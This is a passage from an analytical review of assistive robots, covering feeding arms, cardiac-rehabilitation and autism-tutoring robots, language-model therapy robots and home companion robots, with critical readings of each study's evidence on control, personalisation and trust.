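Before finishing the design, the researchers interviewed 21 care recipients, including Whitneck and Howe. The other 19 were aged 20 to 62 and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. In 90-minute online sessions, they watched videos of the arm feeding people in different situations and discussed what they would need from it.

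Their answers are a good argument against a single fixed design. One person wanted the arm to go as fast as possible until it neared the head, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals. Another felt that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen meant they were no longer in control. A participant with a progressive disease pointed out that the right settings would change as it advanced.

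The researchers sorted the requests into 46 types and counted how many each of three robots could handle. FEAST managed 36. FLAIR, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, managed 15. The third robot, which Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (March 2025), managed 17.

This comparison favours FEAST because participants made their requests after watching its arm, and the researchers both used those requests to develop the system and did the scoring. The 46 types of request include drinking, mouth wiping and detachable fork tips, which have little to do with changing a robot's behaviour by talking to it. The ten that FEAST could not handle include learning preferences over the long term and two that the Nanavati system could handle: letting users adjust the arm's fixed positions, and switching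 between saved settings for different places. Someone who eats in bed one day and in a wheelchair the next might care about those two more than most of the others.

### Six meals at home

In January 2025, the team took FEAST to Whitneck's and Howe's homes for five days. After a practice meal, each ate three meals: one with no other activity, one in front of the television and one with a companion.

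| Meal | Interventions by researchers | Bites picked up | Bites delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitneck, no other activity | 7 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 17 |
| Whitneck, television | 2 | 22 of 27 | 11 of 11 |
| Howe, no other activity | 2 | 29 of 37 | 15 of 17 |
| Howe, companion (protein shake) | 2 | none needed | none needed |
| Howe, television | 4 | 19 of 21 | 18 of 19 |
| Whitneck, companion | 1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

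Overall, the arm picked up 87% of bites and delivered 92%. Most of the 18 interventions dealt with a damaged marker on the mug or an unreliable connection to the web page. In another, the researchers reduced the arm's minimum distance from the mouth from 7 cm to 6 cm, because 7 cm was too far for Whitneck. Limits that suit one person may exclude another, and Whitneck could not change this one.

The six meals exclude two that the team abandoned, one because Howe ran short of time and the other because the arm fell. The arm also fell during his protein shake lunch, possibly because of a drop in voltage. Checking edits to a behaviour tree does not prevent this kind of failure.

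Both users rated the mental and physical workload as low, at 22 and 7 out of 100, compared with an average of 37 in earlier studies. They also said the robot gave them more control and independence than their human caregivers did. Both had been working with the team since late 2022, so a newcomer would probably find FEAST harder to use. During the meals they asked the experimenters 20 questions, partly because they could not always reach the page for asking the robot questions. They thought transparency most needed improvement.

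None of this measures trust. The closest item was the statement "I find this meal-assistance system to be safe", which someone could agree with because a researcher was sitting nearby with an emergency stop button. The users' requests are perhaps better evidence, because they show how much users were willing to leave to the arm. At his first dinner, Howe removed the pages where he had to confirm each action. At lunch the next day he asked for confirmation before deliveries, and on the last day he asked for the confirmation page back again. The fall at lunch may have made him more cautious, or he may simply have wanted more time while talking or watching television. A short trust questionnaire after each meal would have helped distinguish these explanations.

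The occupational therapist, who had not worked on FEAST, invented ten situations and adjusted the robot for each. The therapist rated success at 5 out of 5 and ease at 4.6, and preferred the adjusted robot to the default every time. This preference was almost guaranteed, because each situation described someone the default did not suit. The therapist had also read the list of request types beforehand, and so knew roughly what users might ask for. Still, the test shows that someone outside the team could use the system after one practice meal.

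### A settings menu and a way to take over

In the system that Nanavati and colleagues built, users change the settings directly through a menu, without a language model. They can choose how close the fork comes, how fast it approaches, where the arm pauses, and which steps go ahead without approval. They can try out a movement right after changing it, so they learn what a setting does by watching the arm. When something goes wrong, they can pause the arm, send it back, tell it to try again, or move it themselves with on-screen buttons.

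Five people with motor impairments and one of the system's designers, Jonathan Ko, each used the arm to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The researchers left out manual control and most of the menu to keep things simple, so these meals mainly tested pausing, going back and retrying.

Problems were frequent. Users resolved 47 themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. But one man resolved 22 of the 47, as pop-ups on his phone kept covering the controls. Among the other participants, users and researchers fixed problems about equally often. The paper's text says that the first participant could resolve 16% of his problems and the second 88% of hers, but its counts show the reverse, with 8 of 9 for him and 2 of 12 for her.

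Some failures made the arm less predictable. During two meals, it made a huge, unnecessary swing. In one case, Ko pressed the emergency stop and the arm halted at once. In the other, a researcher pressed it and nothing happened, so a colleague had to shut down the software. Another man pressed "back" to send the arm away from his face, but it came straight back because a setting that let it continue automatically was still on. He could have worked out the cause, but probably not while the fork was moving towards his mouth.

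The researchers fixed that bug and programmed the arm to reject any path with very large rotations, partly because users might find them frightening or unpredictable. Making an arm more predictable may also make it less capable, since this one sometimes could not reach the food without such rotations. At one meal, a researcher had to loosen the rule so that the man could carry on eating.

Four of the five participants, and Ko, agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe while eating with the robot. This is closer to trust than anything in the FEAST study, because it concerns a risk to the person answering. But three researchers were present at each meal, and participants may have been confident in them. Usability ratings ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who could already feed himself with a specially made fork holder.

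Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. This time he had the full menu and manual control, and he needed both. He began every meal by checking the arm's positions, because the bed, plate, laptop and mouth-operated joystick were never in quite the same place. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detection, so a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he did not want the arm to approach by itself, because he feared it would come near his eyes.

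He set the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, which reduced a long series of manual commands to one button press. The designers had not thought of this. The movement suited him, and he could predict it completely because he had designed it and triggered it himself.

The arm picked up at least 80% of bites by itself at five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80% by itself at six. Ko found it "weirdly empowering" to eat this way, even if it took three times as long. He ate while watching television, alongside a caregiver, and while a caregiver did the laundry, but he could not eat while working because the robot needed too much of his attention.

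### How much autonomy people want

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) is the usual source cited against the assumption, often made by engineers, that a robot should do as much as possible by itself. The researchers tested a feeding arm with ten people with limited mobility. In its least autonomous mode, the user chose how the fork should pick up the fruit, how it should approach the mouth and when. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of these decisions. The researchers also had the robot make mistakes in some trials. Eight more people watched videos of the same modes.

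The study found no statistically significant difference between the modes, but later citations make this result sound stronger than it is. Participants did not clearly prefer more autonomy, and with so few of them, the study could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. The experiment also didn't include a fully autonomous mode, although participants had used one earlier and agreed that making the choices themselves was more work. One man wanted to give a single command and leave everything except the speed to the robot.

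On average, participants said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30% of the time and failed deliveries about 25% of the time. Nanavati and colleagues later re-analysed the answers about pick-ups with a different kind of average and got a stricter standard of 80% success. FEAST met that standard overall, and Ko's robot met it at half his meals.

Full manual control is rarely a practical alternative. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study had a robot arm without any autonomy, and estimated that bringing one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take 45 minutes. The experimental robot took about a minute and a half.

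Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked a related question: how far people would feel in control of their actions and the results when using different robots. They described four household robots to 21 people and asked six questions about each, including how predictable the outcomes would be. The answers, averaged on a scale from 1 to 5, led to this model:

sense of agency = 3.37 − 0.87 (if the robot acts by itself) − 2.00 (if a third party programs or operates it) + 0.98 (if both apply)

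| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| User operates it remotely | 3.4 |
| User teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| Manufacturer programs it, then it acts by itself | 1.5 |
| Hired professional operates it remotely | 1.4 |

If the user trusts the third party, the model adds 1.25, which raises the score for the hired professional to 2.6. Involving someone else therefore reduces people's sense of agency more than the robot's independence does. This supports the idea behind FEAST that users who have set a robot's rules can let it act by itself without feeling powerless. But 2.5 is below the middle of the scale, so the paper's claim that such a robot "highly preserved" users' sense of agency is generous. FEAST's users also set only some of its rules, and a language model interprets their wishes, so it is unclear which of these scores would apply to them.

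The respondents' preferences changed with the risk of the task. For watering plants or collecting the post, most were happy with a robot that acted by itself. For fetching prescription medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves, and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

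Yang and colleagues recruited respondents aged 18 to 34 at a university and asked them to rate descriptions of robots rather than real ones. People who cannot move their arms may feel differently about operating a robot manually. For them, more control can mean more work, which they may enjoy less the hungrier they are.

### When the next bite should come

The conflict between control and effort is especially clear in deciding when to offer a bite. A human caregiver watches for an open mouth or a pause in the conversation. A robot can wait for a signal, run on a timer or try to predict the right moment, but each method has a drawback when people eat together.

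Opening the mouth is an obvious way to signal FEAST, but it was a nuisance for Howe because people also open their mouths to talk. He taught FEAST to respond instead when he held his mouth open for five seconds. To create a signal like this, the user describes it and records a few examples with and without it. The language model then writes a small program to detect it. Howe's detector classified 83% of his examples correctly. Whitneck found the original signal convenient and kept it, because its detector responded only to a very wide mouth and ordinary talking did not trigger it.

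Whitneck tried a 100-second timer at the meal with company. It made the meal more stressful: "I kept watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation." The arm was predictable, but Whitneck had to keep track of it. Whitneck said the timer would be much longer next time. But 100 seconds is the longest wait FEAST permits before picking up a bite, so the check would presumably reject a longer one.

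With buttons and voice commands, the user decides when the arm moves but has to remember to tell it to. In the campus meals, one man left the fork in front of his face for about two minutes while he talked. He controlled his phone by voice, so he couldn't send the arm away while he was chewing or others were speaking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred voice control when eating alone, but generally rated a web page higher when eating with someone else. One participant complained that the voice system interrupted the conversation.

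Other researchers have trained software to predict when people eating in a group will want their next bite. Good predictions would spare users the signalling, but the robot's reasons for moving would again be hidden from them. As a compromise, the software could predict the moment but move the arm only halfway, where it would wait for the user to open her mouth. She would then need to foresee only that the fork never comes closer without her signal. Small delays may matter less than engineers expect, since none of the participants in the 2020 study noticed when the robot deliberately waited an extra five seconds.

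### People who cannot configure a robot

The case for user control is strongest for people like Ko, who can work out what is wrong and enjoy fixing it. But when the researchers showed Ko how they modelled the space around him so that the arm would avoid obstacles, even he asked them to automate it, because "just the thought of it makes my head hurt". Whitneck thought that creating a full set of preferences for each new situation would be too much work, and suggested that users describe where they were eating and let the robot propose settings to refine. This would save effort while still letting users see and approve each change.

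Caregivers also have to set up the arm, cut the food and choose dishes that a fork can pick up. Ko expected that if this took too long, his caregivers would offer to feed him themselves, and he thought that would be reasonable. One caregiver said they had no time to set up the robot on busy mornings.

All the people who tested these systems at home could operate a tablet or computer, describe what they wanted and notice when they hadn't got it. Many people who need help with eating, including some with dementia or with speech problems after a stroke, cannot do all three. A relative or care worker would then choose the settings for them. The arm might still suit the person eating and behave consistently, but only whoever chose the settings would know what to expect.

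That person may also have different priorities. A care worker with six people to feed might choose high speed, the shortest wait and no confirmations. FEAST would accept all of these, even for someone who has to eat slowly to avoid choking. Its makers already adjust one safety limit to the individual, the range of head positions in which the arm will approach. They could do the same for speed by having a therapist set a maximum for each person that no request could override.

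## Therapy robots that adapt to one person over months

FEAST changes only when someone asks it to. A therapy robot that works with the same person every week can build its own record of that person and use it to adapt, which could help people who cannot configure a machine. Andriella and colleagues describe therapy as involving long-term contact but a narrow task, so a robot can learn about its user while staying within fixed limits.

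A heart clinic in Bogotá, Colombia, tried such a robot with patients recovering from heart attacks, heart surgery and similar conditions. Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues (2022), in *Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation*, report on 2.5 years of work with 43 patients, 26 of whom completed the programme. Patients came twice a week for about 18 weeks and walked on a treadmill for 15 to 20 minutes each time. Around 20 people exercised together, so staff could check each person's heart rate only every five to seven minutes. Dropout was another concern, since 15% to 50% of people leave cardiac rehabilitation early.

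### A treadmill coach that remembers

The coach was NAO, the small humanoid from the Plymouth pill study. It stood in front of the treadmill and received data from a heart-rate monitor, a laser that tracked the patient's steps, and a tablet camera that detected whether the patient was looking straight ahead, since looking down on a treadmill can cause dizziness and falls. NAO offered encouragement, corrected the patient's posture and asked every seven minutes how hard the exercise felt. It asked whether the patient felt well if their heart rate passed a warning level, and called for a doctor and waved if it passed a critical level.

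In the study, one group exercised with the sensors and the tablet but no robot, a second had a robot that treated everyone alike, and the third had a personalised robot.

The personalised robot first had to work out who was on the treadmill. Its software compared a photograph from the tablet with the faces of known patients, estimated the person's gender, age and height, and noted the time, because patients had regular appointments. A Bayesian network, a method for combining uncertain clues, turned all this into a probability for each possible person. The software then calculated how clear the result was:

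quality = (highest probability − second-highest probability) × number of known patients

If NAO had ten patients on record and gave the most likely one a probability of 0.30 and the next 0.10, the quality score would be 2.0. When the score was above a set threshold, NAO greeted the most likely patient by name and asked for confirmation on the tablet. Otherwise it treated the person as new. Each confirmation also updated the patient's stored description, so the software could adjust to new glasses or a haircut.

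After that, the robot used the patient's name every two to four minutes. It told the patient whether the treadmill settings were harder than last time and whether the previous session had gone well, and at the end it compared the number of difficulties in the two sessions. If the patient had missed appointments, it mentioned this and said it hoped everything was all right.

The robot personalised only what it said. Medical staff still set the treadmill's speed and slope, so patients never had to wonder whether the robot would change the exercise.

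### The effect of the robot and the effect of personalising it

Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues (2021), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World*, had already compared the generic robot with no robot. The figures from both papers give this picture, with the reasons for leaving worked out from their totals:

| | No robot | Generic robot | Personalised robot |
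|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Completed | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Dropped out | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Stopped for reasons beyond their control | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Average months to finish | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Rise in recovery heart rate | 68% | 136% | 110% |

Céspedes and colleagues conclude that the robot increased adherence by 13.3 percentage points, but this is a difference of two patients out of 15, which could easily be chance. Patients with a robot also finished sooner, but only by about three days. According to the clinic's records, 14 patients outside the study took an average of 5.7 months to finish, so joining the study seems to have made more difference than the robot did. This comparison is also doubtful, because some of the study's early patients finished after only 23 to 33 sessions, before the researchers fixed the number at 36.

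The table cannot show whether personalisation kept people in the programme. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped the study in March 2020, when six of the 13 patients with the personalised robot were still partway through. Only one had dropped out by then, but others might have done so if the study had continued. Irfan and colleagues accept that they have no conclusive evidence on this.

The last row gives the average rise, from the first six sessions to the last six, in the clinic's main measure of recovery. This measure is the fall in heart rate during the minute after training, divided by the resting rate. Someone whose heart slows from 120 to 99 beats a minute and whose resting rate is 70 scores 21 ÷ 70, or 0.30. A higher score suggests a healthier heart. In the last six sessions, patients with the generic robot scored significantly higher than both other groups.

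This is the best evidence that the robot helped, but it has weaknesses. More than half of the patients who finished with the generic robot were obese, compared with none of those without a robot, so the groups differed from the start. Two patients without a robot got worse, which pulled down their group's average. In one test, 32% of the robot group's measurements passed a healthy threshold, against 17% in the group without a robot. But those 114 measurements came from only 20 people, and treating them as separate cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The patients without a robot also received no spoken coaching, so a talking tablet might have worked just as well.

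The two robots are even harder to compare, because staff set the treadmill faster and steeper for the personalised group from the first sessions, and harder training may have slowed these patients' recovery after exercise. Irfan and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the harder settings. Staff may have trusted the robot's monitoring more by then, since the personalised arm began two years after the others. They may have used the robot's progress reports to set the treadmill, or the patients may have been fitter.

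If staff did push patients harder because a robot was monitoring them, the patients' safety depended more on the staff's reliance on the robot than on how the patients felt about it. One clinician told Céspedes and colleagues, "I feel more secure due to the robot's continuous monitoring". Whether that confidence was justified depends on how reliable the alarms were. The robot sometimes malfunctioned and called for help repeatedly, and the heart-rate sensor sometimes lost its connection. False alarms are a nuisance, but a missed alarm could be fatal, and neither paper reports how often alarms were missed.

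### When the robot forgets who you are

In an earlier four-week test with 14 people, the recognition software had identified 93.2% of them correctly. In the clinic, it recognised only 38% of returning patients and identified only 44% of new patients as new. The main cause was the face-recognition component, which classified most people as unknown. At a 38% recognition rate, someone who came back 35 times after a first visit would get the right greeting about 13 times.

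The confirmation step should have kept one patient's history from appearing in another's session. It also let patients see every mistake. On video, they smiled when the robot recognised them and reacted badly when it misidentified them.

Patients who finished the study with the personalised robot rated it significantly less useful than the other patients rated the generic robot. Irfan and colleagues attribute this to the robot's failures to recognise and remember patients. That is plausible, but six patients were too few to test well whether those the robot forgot most often gave the lowest ratings.

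The questionnaire also measured trust. Both robot groups reported more trust than 20 patients who had only heard about the system and watched a video, but the difference between the two robot groups was not significant. The study therefore offers no evidence that personalisation raised trust. It also did not collect final ratings from the people who dropped out, who may have trusted the robot least.

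The six patients nevertheless liked the personal touches. Their median ratings were 5 out of 5 for enjoyment and 4.5 for feeling attached to the robot. One felt confident because "I know that it is personalised and constantly monitoring my performance". Others found the robot repetitive, and its repeated mentions of their difficulties made some worry that they were recovering badly. Comparing a session with the previous one is a poor guide to recovery, since a patient who is getting fitter may have more difficulties when the treadmill is steeper.

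Patients could have typed their names on the tablet, and the robot could still have addressed them by name, tracked their progress and noticed absences. Irfan and colleagues considered this but hesitated because patients enjoyed being recognised. Since recognition succeeded only 38% of the time, typing names seems the better choice. Failing to recognise someone who has come twice a week for three months is a visible lapse in competence, of the kind that lowers trust in robots in other settings. It may also have made the robot's accurate progress reports less convincing.

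### A maths tutor that learns the right level

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019), the robot itself decided how hard each child should work, a decision that clinic staff had made for the Bogotá patients. Kiwi, a small tabletop robot, stayed in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for an average of 41 days each. It played a space explorer who needed the child's help to get home, and the child helped by playing maths games on a touchscreen.

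Five controllers, each a separate part of the software, produced Kiwi's behaviour:

- The disclosure controller told the child something about the robot, such as which planet it needed to reach.
- The promise controller said that they would get there if the child finished the day's games.
- The instruction controller set each game and its difficulty.
- The feedback controller chose a hint after a mistake.
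- The inquiry controller asked the child about their day at the end.

A meta-controller switched the controllers on in a fixed order, and only the instruction and feedback controllers learned from the child. Every session therefore had the same story and structure, while the difficulty and hints could change. This makes sense for children who may pay less attention when a robot becomes unpredictable.

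The instruction controller used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the value of each possible action and corrects the estimate after seeing the result. The state was the current game, one of ten. The action was a difficulty level from 1 to 5, which gives 50 combinations to learn about. The reward was simple:

reward = difficulty level, if the child made no more than five mistakes

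reward = −(difficulty level), if the child made more

After each game, Q-learning updates the value of the combination the child has just played:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best value in the next game − old value)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *γ* sets how much weight it gives to later games. Clabaugh and colleagues don't report their settings, so this example uses 0.2 for *α* and 0.5 for *γ*. A child plays a game of packing moon rocks at level 4, which has a value of 2.0 so far, and makes six mistakes, giving a reward of −4. If the best value in the next game is 3.0, the new value of level 4 is 2.0 + 0.2 × (−4 + 0.5 × 3.0 − 2.0), or 1.1. If level 3 had a value of 1.8 in the moon-rock game, it would now be the better choice for next time. If the child had made two mistakes instead of six, the reward would have been +4 and the value of level 4 would have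 risen to 2.7.

The reward favours the hardest level that a child can usually finish. Suppose a child always succeeds at level 3 and succeeds at level 5 nine times in ten. Level 3 earns 3 points a game, while level 5 earns an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5, or 4. The program would settle on level 5, which may well be right for learning. But it would make the same choice for a child who was so upset by the one failed game that she refused to play again, because the reward doesn't account for how she feels.

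Feedback worked similarly, with four levels of hint for each game. The mildest repeated the goal ("We need to have a total of five energy crystals inside the box"), and the strongest gave the exact number still to add. The reward included a bonus of 5 if the child stayed within the allowed number of mistakes, minus a penalty for stronger hints. The penalty shrank as the child made more mistakes or asked for help more often, so a strong hint reduced the reward only slightly when a child was struggling. After more than five mistakes, Kiwi suggested trying something else.

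### What the children gained

Sixteen children took a standard maths test before the robot's stay and again at the end of it. On average they gained 7.0 points in numerical operations and 7.1 in mathematical reasoning, which are medium-sized improvements on a scale where about 100 is average for a child's age. All the children were also receiving full-time education and therapy, and the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from school or from taking the same kind of test twice. The abstract mentions long-term retention, but a test at the end of the stay cannot show whether the gains lasted after the robot left.

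It is even less clear that personalisation produced the gains. The difficulty level took more than 100 games to begin to settle. Clabaugh and colleagues equate this with around ten sessions, out of an average of 14, but they also report about 300 games per child, which would make it only a third of the total. Either way, Kiwi spent much of its stay finding out what suited the child. The researchers also report that every child they tested improved, whether or not the program had found a suitable level. They describe one child as a case where the system failed to adapt, yet that child gained 15 and 12 points, and elsewhere they count the same child among their successes.

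Among the seven children with usable video, those whose level settled low were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that the search for a level made these children sit through too many hard games first. They may also have liked maths less. A fixed rule, such as moving down one level after two failures, would adapt within minutes, and a parent could predict what it would do. Clabaugh and colleagues describe an earlier month-long study by Brian Scassellati and colleagues that set difficulty by fixed thresholds. The autistic children in that study became more engaged, and their attention to adults improved even when the robot was absent.

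On average, the children were engaged 65% of the time, with no decline over the month, and more often when Kiwi had just spoken. This is a good result for a robot that families could switch off whenever they liked. The interviewers asked whether Kiwi was the child's friend, listened to them and knew them, but not whether the child believed its hints or whether parents trusted its choice of level. One seven-year-old thought the robot had not adapted at all, probably because even its hardest games were too easy.

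### What stroke patients said about trust

Interviews with adults can assess trust more directly than counts of sessions or glances. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, held 29 interviews with 16 patients at a rehabilitation centre in Israel. Over five to seven weeks, the patients did up to 15 sessions of game-based exercises for an impaired arm. Nine received instructions and feedback from the humanoid robot Pepper and seven from a computer. The exercises and wording were identical for both groups.

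| Patients who | Robot (9) | Computer (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system to do its job | 7 | 2 |
| Spoke well of its social skills | 4 | 4 |
| Said it helped their hand | 7 | 2 |
| Said it helped their memory or spatial perception | 3 | 4 |
| Preferred it to a human therapist | 3 | 4 |
| Tolerated its failures | 5 | 4 |

Pepper's users trusted it more for what it did than for its companionship. One said, "Machines cannot generate emotional relations", yet credited the system with helping to heal their hand. Koren and colleagues suggest that a humanoid body raised expectations of social ability that Pepper could not meet, whereas nobody expected much from a computer. This fits the wider finding that performance matters most to trust, and designers should be wary of relying on gestures and small talk to earn it.

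The patients disagreed about Pepper's errors. "He is mistaken too many times", one complained, while another said, "Despite the errors, I still think one can accept his opinion and trust him". The second patient may have been generous or judged that the errors did not affect the exercises. The interviews don't record how often Pepper was wrong with each patient, so there is no way to tell whose trust was better calibrated.

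A gap at least as large as the one between 7 of 9 and 2 of 7 would arise by chance alone about one time in eight in groups this small. The robot's users were also younger, with an average age of 52 compared with 66. The researchers judged trust in the system's function largely by asking whether the treatment had helped. In the robot group, the patients who were satisfied with the therapy were the same ones who trusted the robot to do its job, and the two dissatisfied patients were also pessimistic about their recovery. One of them said, "My life is over", so that patient's low opinion of Pepper is weak evidence about the robot itself.

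This study compared a robot with a computer, not a personalised robot with a generic one, but it suggests where personalisation might help. Some patients would have liked a robot that kept to the exercises, while others enjoyed the robot's friendliness, so one manner could not suit them all. The interviews were part of a larger trial, which 26 of 33 patients completed, according to *Sensor-Based Hand and Upper-Limb Movement Intention Recognition in Post-Stroke Rehabilitation*.

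### Therapy robots with language models

NAO drew its encouragement from 24 scripted phrases, and the Bogotá patients complained that it repeated itself. Robots that use a language model are not limited to a script and can respond to what a person has just said. Researchers have begun to try them in therapy and hospitals. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a pilot of a robot that talks with patients and a study in a hospital's geriatric unit.

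In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 26 students daily exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The students did the exercises at home for two weeks with either a robot or a chatbot, both of which used a language model. Over that time, students became more engaged with the robot and told it more intimate things, while both measures fell for the chatbot. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) found that a robot of this kind reduced distress and short-term anxiety more than a chatbot or worksheets did.

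Telling a machine something private makes a person vulnerable, so increasingly intimate disclosures are better behavioural evidence of trust than attendance. They don't show whether the robot deserved that trust. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because it varied the robot's body and how much time had passed.

A newer system does more to support long use but personalises little. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) pairs Blossom, a cheap open-source robot, with a website that shows the exercises. In the laboratory, 103 students with raised anxiety each did three exercises in one session. Their stress fell steeply, and they rated the system's usability at an average of 79 out of 100. There was no comparison group, so an hour of sitting quietly might also have reduced their stress. Four women in their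 twenties then used the system at home for six weeks and rated its usability at 87.5.

Users could customise the robot, Blossom, by choosing among three voices and setting the volume. They wore wristbands that recorded their heart rate, and some had suggested that the robot should respond to such signals, but the researchers used the data only for analysis. The researchers also instructed the language model to acknowledge a digression and then return to the exercise, so the session followed a predictable course even though the robot's exact words were hard to foresee. Users were confused when the website sometimes still showed Blossom as talking after it had finished, because they weren't sure whether they had missed something.

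*ELLA* (2026) restricts a language model more tightly. Its robot told stories to ten young children at home for eight days to help their language develop. Parents chose four words their child did not yet know, and the researchers read every generated story before the robot arrived. Parents could therefore know what the robot would teach, even though each child's stories were different. Checking content in advance would be harder in a programme that lasts for months and draws on what happened the previous day, although personalisation should have the most to offer there.

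### Engagement, attendance and trust

There is fairly good evidence that socially assistive robots help with motivation, but less support for the common view, repeated in *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy*, that they also show promise for adherence. Kiwi's users stayed engaged for a month, Bogotá patients kept smiling at NAO and talking to it, and most of Pepper's users were glad to have it. On adherence, *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* reports a trial of a play-based therapy for autistic children, in which the nine children who worked with a robot attended 91.7% of their sessions on average. Six of the eight who worked with a human instructor attended every session, and that group's average comes to about 97%. Caregivers still rated the robot sessions more highly, although many never returned the questionnaire, especially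 in the instructor group.

Engagement may not lead to lasting benefit either. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes an eight-week trial designed around that distinction. The researchers randomly assigned autistic children to keep a penguin-shaped consumer robot at home or have it taken away, and assessed both groups at the start and after four and eight weeks. A similar test would have been useful for Kiwi, since a child can be absorbed in a robot's maths games without using the maths elsewhere.

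Neither kind of evidence is a substitute for measuring trust. For example, a patient in Bogotá who enjoyed NAO's company might have kept coming long after he stopped expecting the robot to identify him by name.

The Bogotá clinic came close to collecting the missing evidence. NAO asked patients to confirm its guess at every session, which could have provided a record of how often it recognised each patient correctly. The final questionnaire included questions on whether the robot recognised them correctly and remembered their previous sessions. Comparing the answers with the record would have shown whether patients' confidence in the robot's memory matched its performance, and whether its errors had lowered their trust in its heart-rate alarms. Irfan and colleagues report no such comparison, and six patients would have been too few to settle either question.

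## Companion and helper robots in older people's homes

Unlike a therapy robot, which has a narrow job and often a professional nearby, a robot in an older person's home has to fit in with meals, moods, visitors and several carers. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) tested such robots with older people and with the relatives and professionals who look after them, which few field studies have done.

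The study took place in late 2022 in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands, as part of the European project Guardian. It had 90 participants, mostly in groups of three: a person aged 65 or over who needed professional care, a relative or friend who helped them, and a care worker. Nine of the Swiss participants only discussed the system in focus groups, so 81 people took part in the home trials, which lasted six weeks in Italy and two weeks in the other countries.

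The main robot was Misty, which had been the puzzle partner in Heron and Lau's experiment. In this study it stayed on a table because the researchers had disabled its ability to drive, to avoid causing falls. Carers entered reminders and suggestions in an app, and Misty spoke them aloud while moving its head and arms. The older person replied by tapping a tablet. Misty made sounds when someone touched it but could not respond to speech. Dutch participants also tried Lizz, an animated character on a tablet, and spent a week with each.

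The researchers interviewed people at the beginning, middle and end of each trial, and took notes instead of recording them to be less intrusive. They identified six factors that shaped people's experience: personalisation, interactivity, embodiment (the robot's physical or virtual form), ethical considerations such as privacy and control, connectedness with other people, and dignity. They were already looking for the first four, which came from earlier stages of the project, but connectedness and dignity were new. Some older people were ashamed to have a robot at home because it showed that they needed care, which the researchers could easily have missed in a laboratory study.

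### What people wanted from Misty

Hofstede and colleagues conclude that personalisation and interactivity mattered most. Personalisation included fitting reminders to the person's day. One woman had to take her medication at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, but the Misty robot could only give reminders at set times. A button to press after dinner might have been enough, without a user model.

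People could also customise Misty's volume, speaking speed and the gender of its voice. In the Netherlands, the researchers also wrote messages about each person's interests, such as a favourite sports team. Dutch participants quoted these messages with pleasure, while the Italians and Swiss did not recall the messages they had received. Hofstede and colleagues suggest that personalisation made the difference. It may have, but the trials also differed in language, length and number of robots. And because a researcher had typed in the personal details, users could greatly overestimate how much information Misty had about them.

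People mostly used "interactivity" to mean conversation. They compared Misty with Siri and Google Assistant, and some were disappointed within days. "I keep on chatting to her, but she does not respond", said one Dutch participant. Care workers also wanted more useful responses. They thought that if someone said they felt unwell, the robot should offer to call a relative, nurse or doctor instead of saying that tomorrow would be better.

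The older participants said they always followed Misty's reminders, but they rated the robot's influence on them low, with average scores between 1.8 and 3.6 out of 7. They may have been going to do the same things anyway. One said of the reminders that "it was always already in my head to do so". The study did not analyse how often people used the robot, so it cannot confirm how much they relied on it.

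Most people were fairly satisfied despite their complaints. Average satisfaction ranged from 4.4 to 6.2 out of 7 in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Italian average was 2.5, but that figure is unreliable because the reported spread is too wide to be possible on a 1-to-7 scale.

### Robbie in New Hampshire

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a robot in the home of Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, takes care of him. They could not find enough home care workers, and their second service dog had died, so Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs.

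Instead they got a Stretch 4, a newer model of the wheeled robot that Falcon and colleagues showed to older adults. The couple call it Robbie. Begum's laboratory runs the pilot with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. Several times a day, Robbie leaves its charging station and rolls into the living room. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and if he says yes, its screen switches from a face to an exercise video. It also reminds him to take his medication, eat lunch and drink water.

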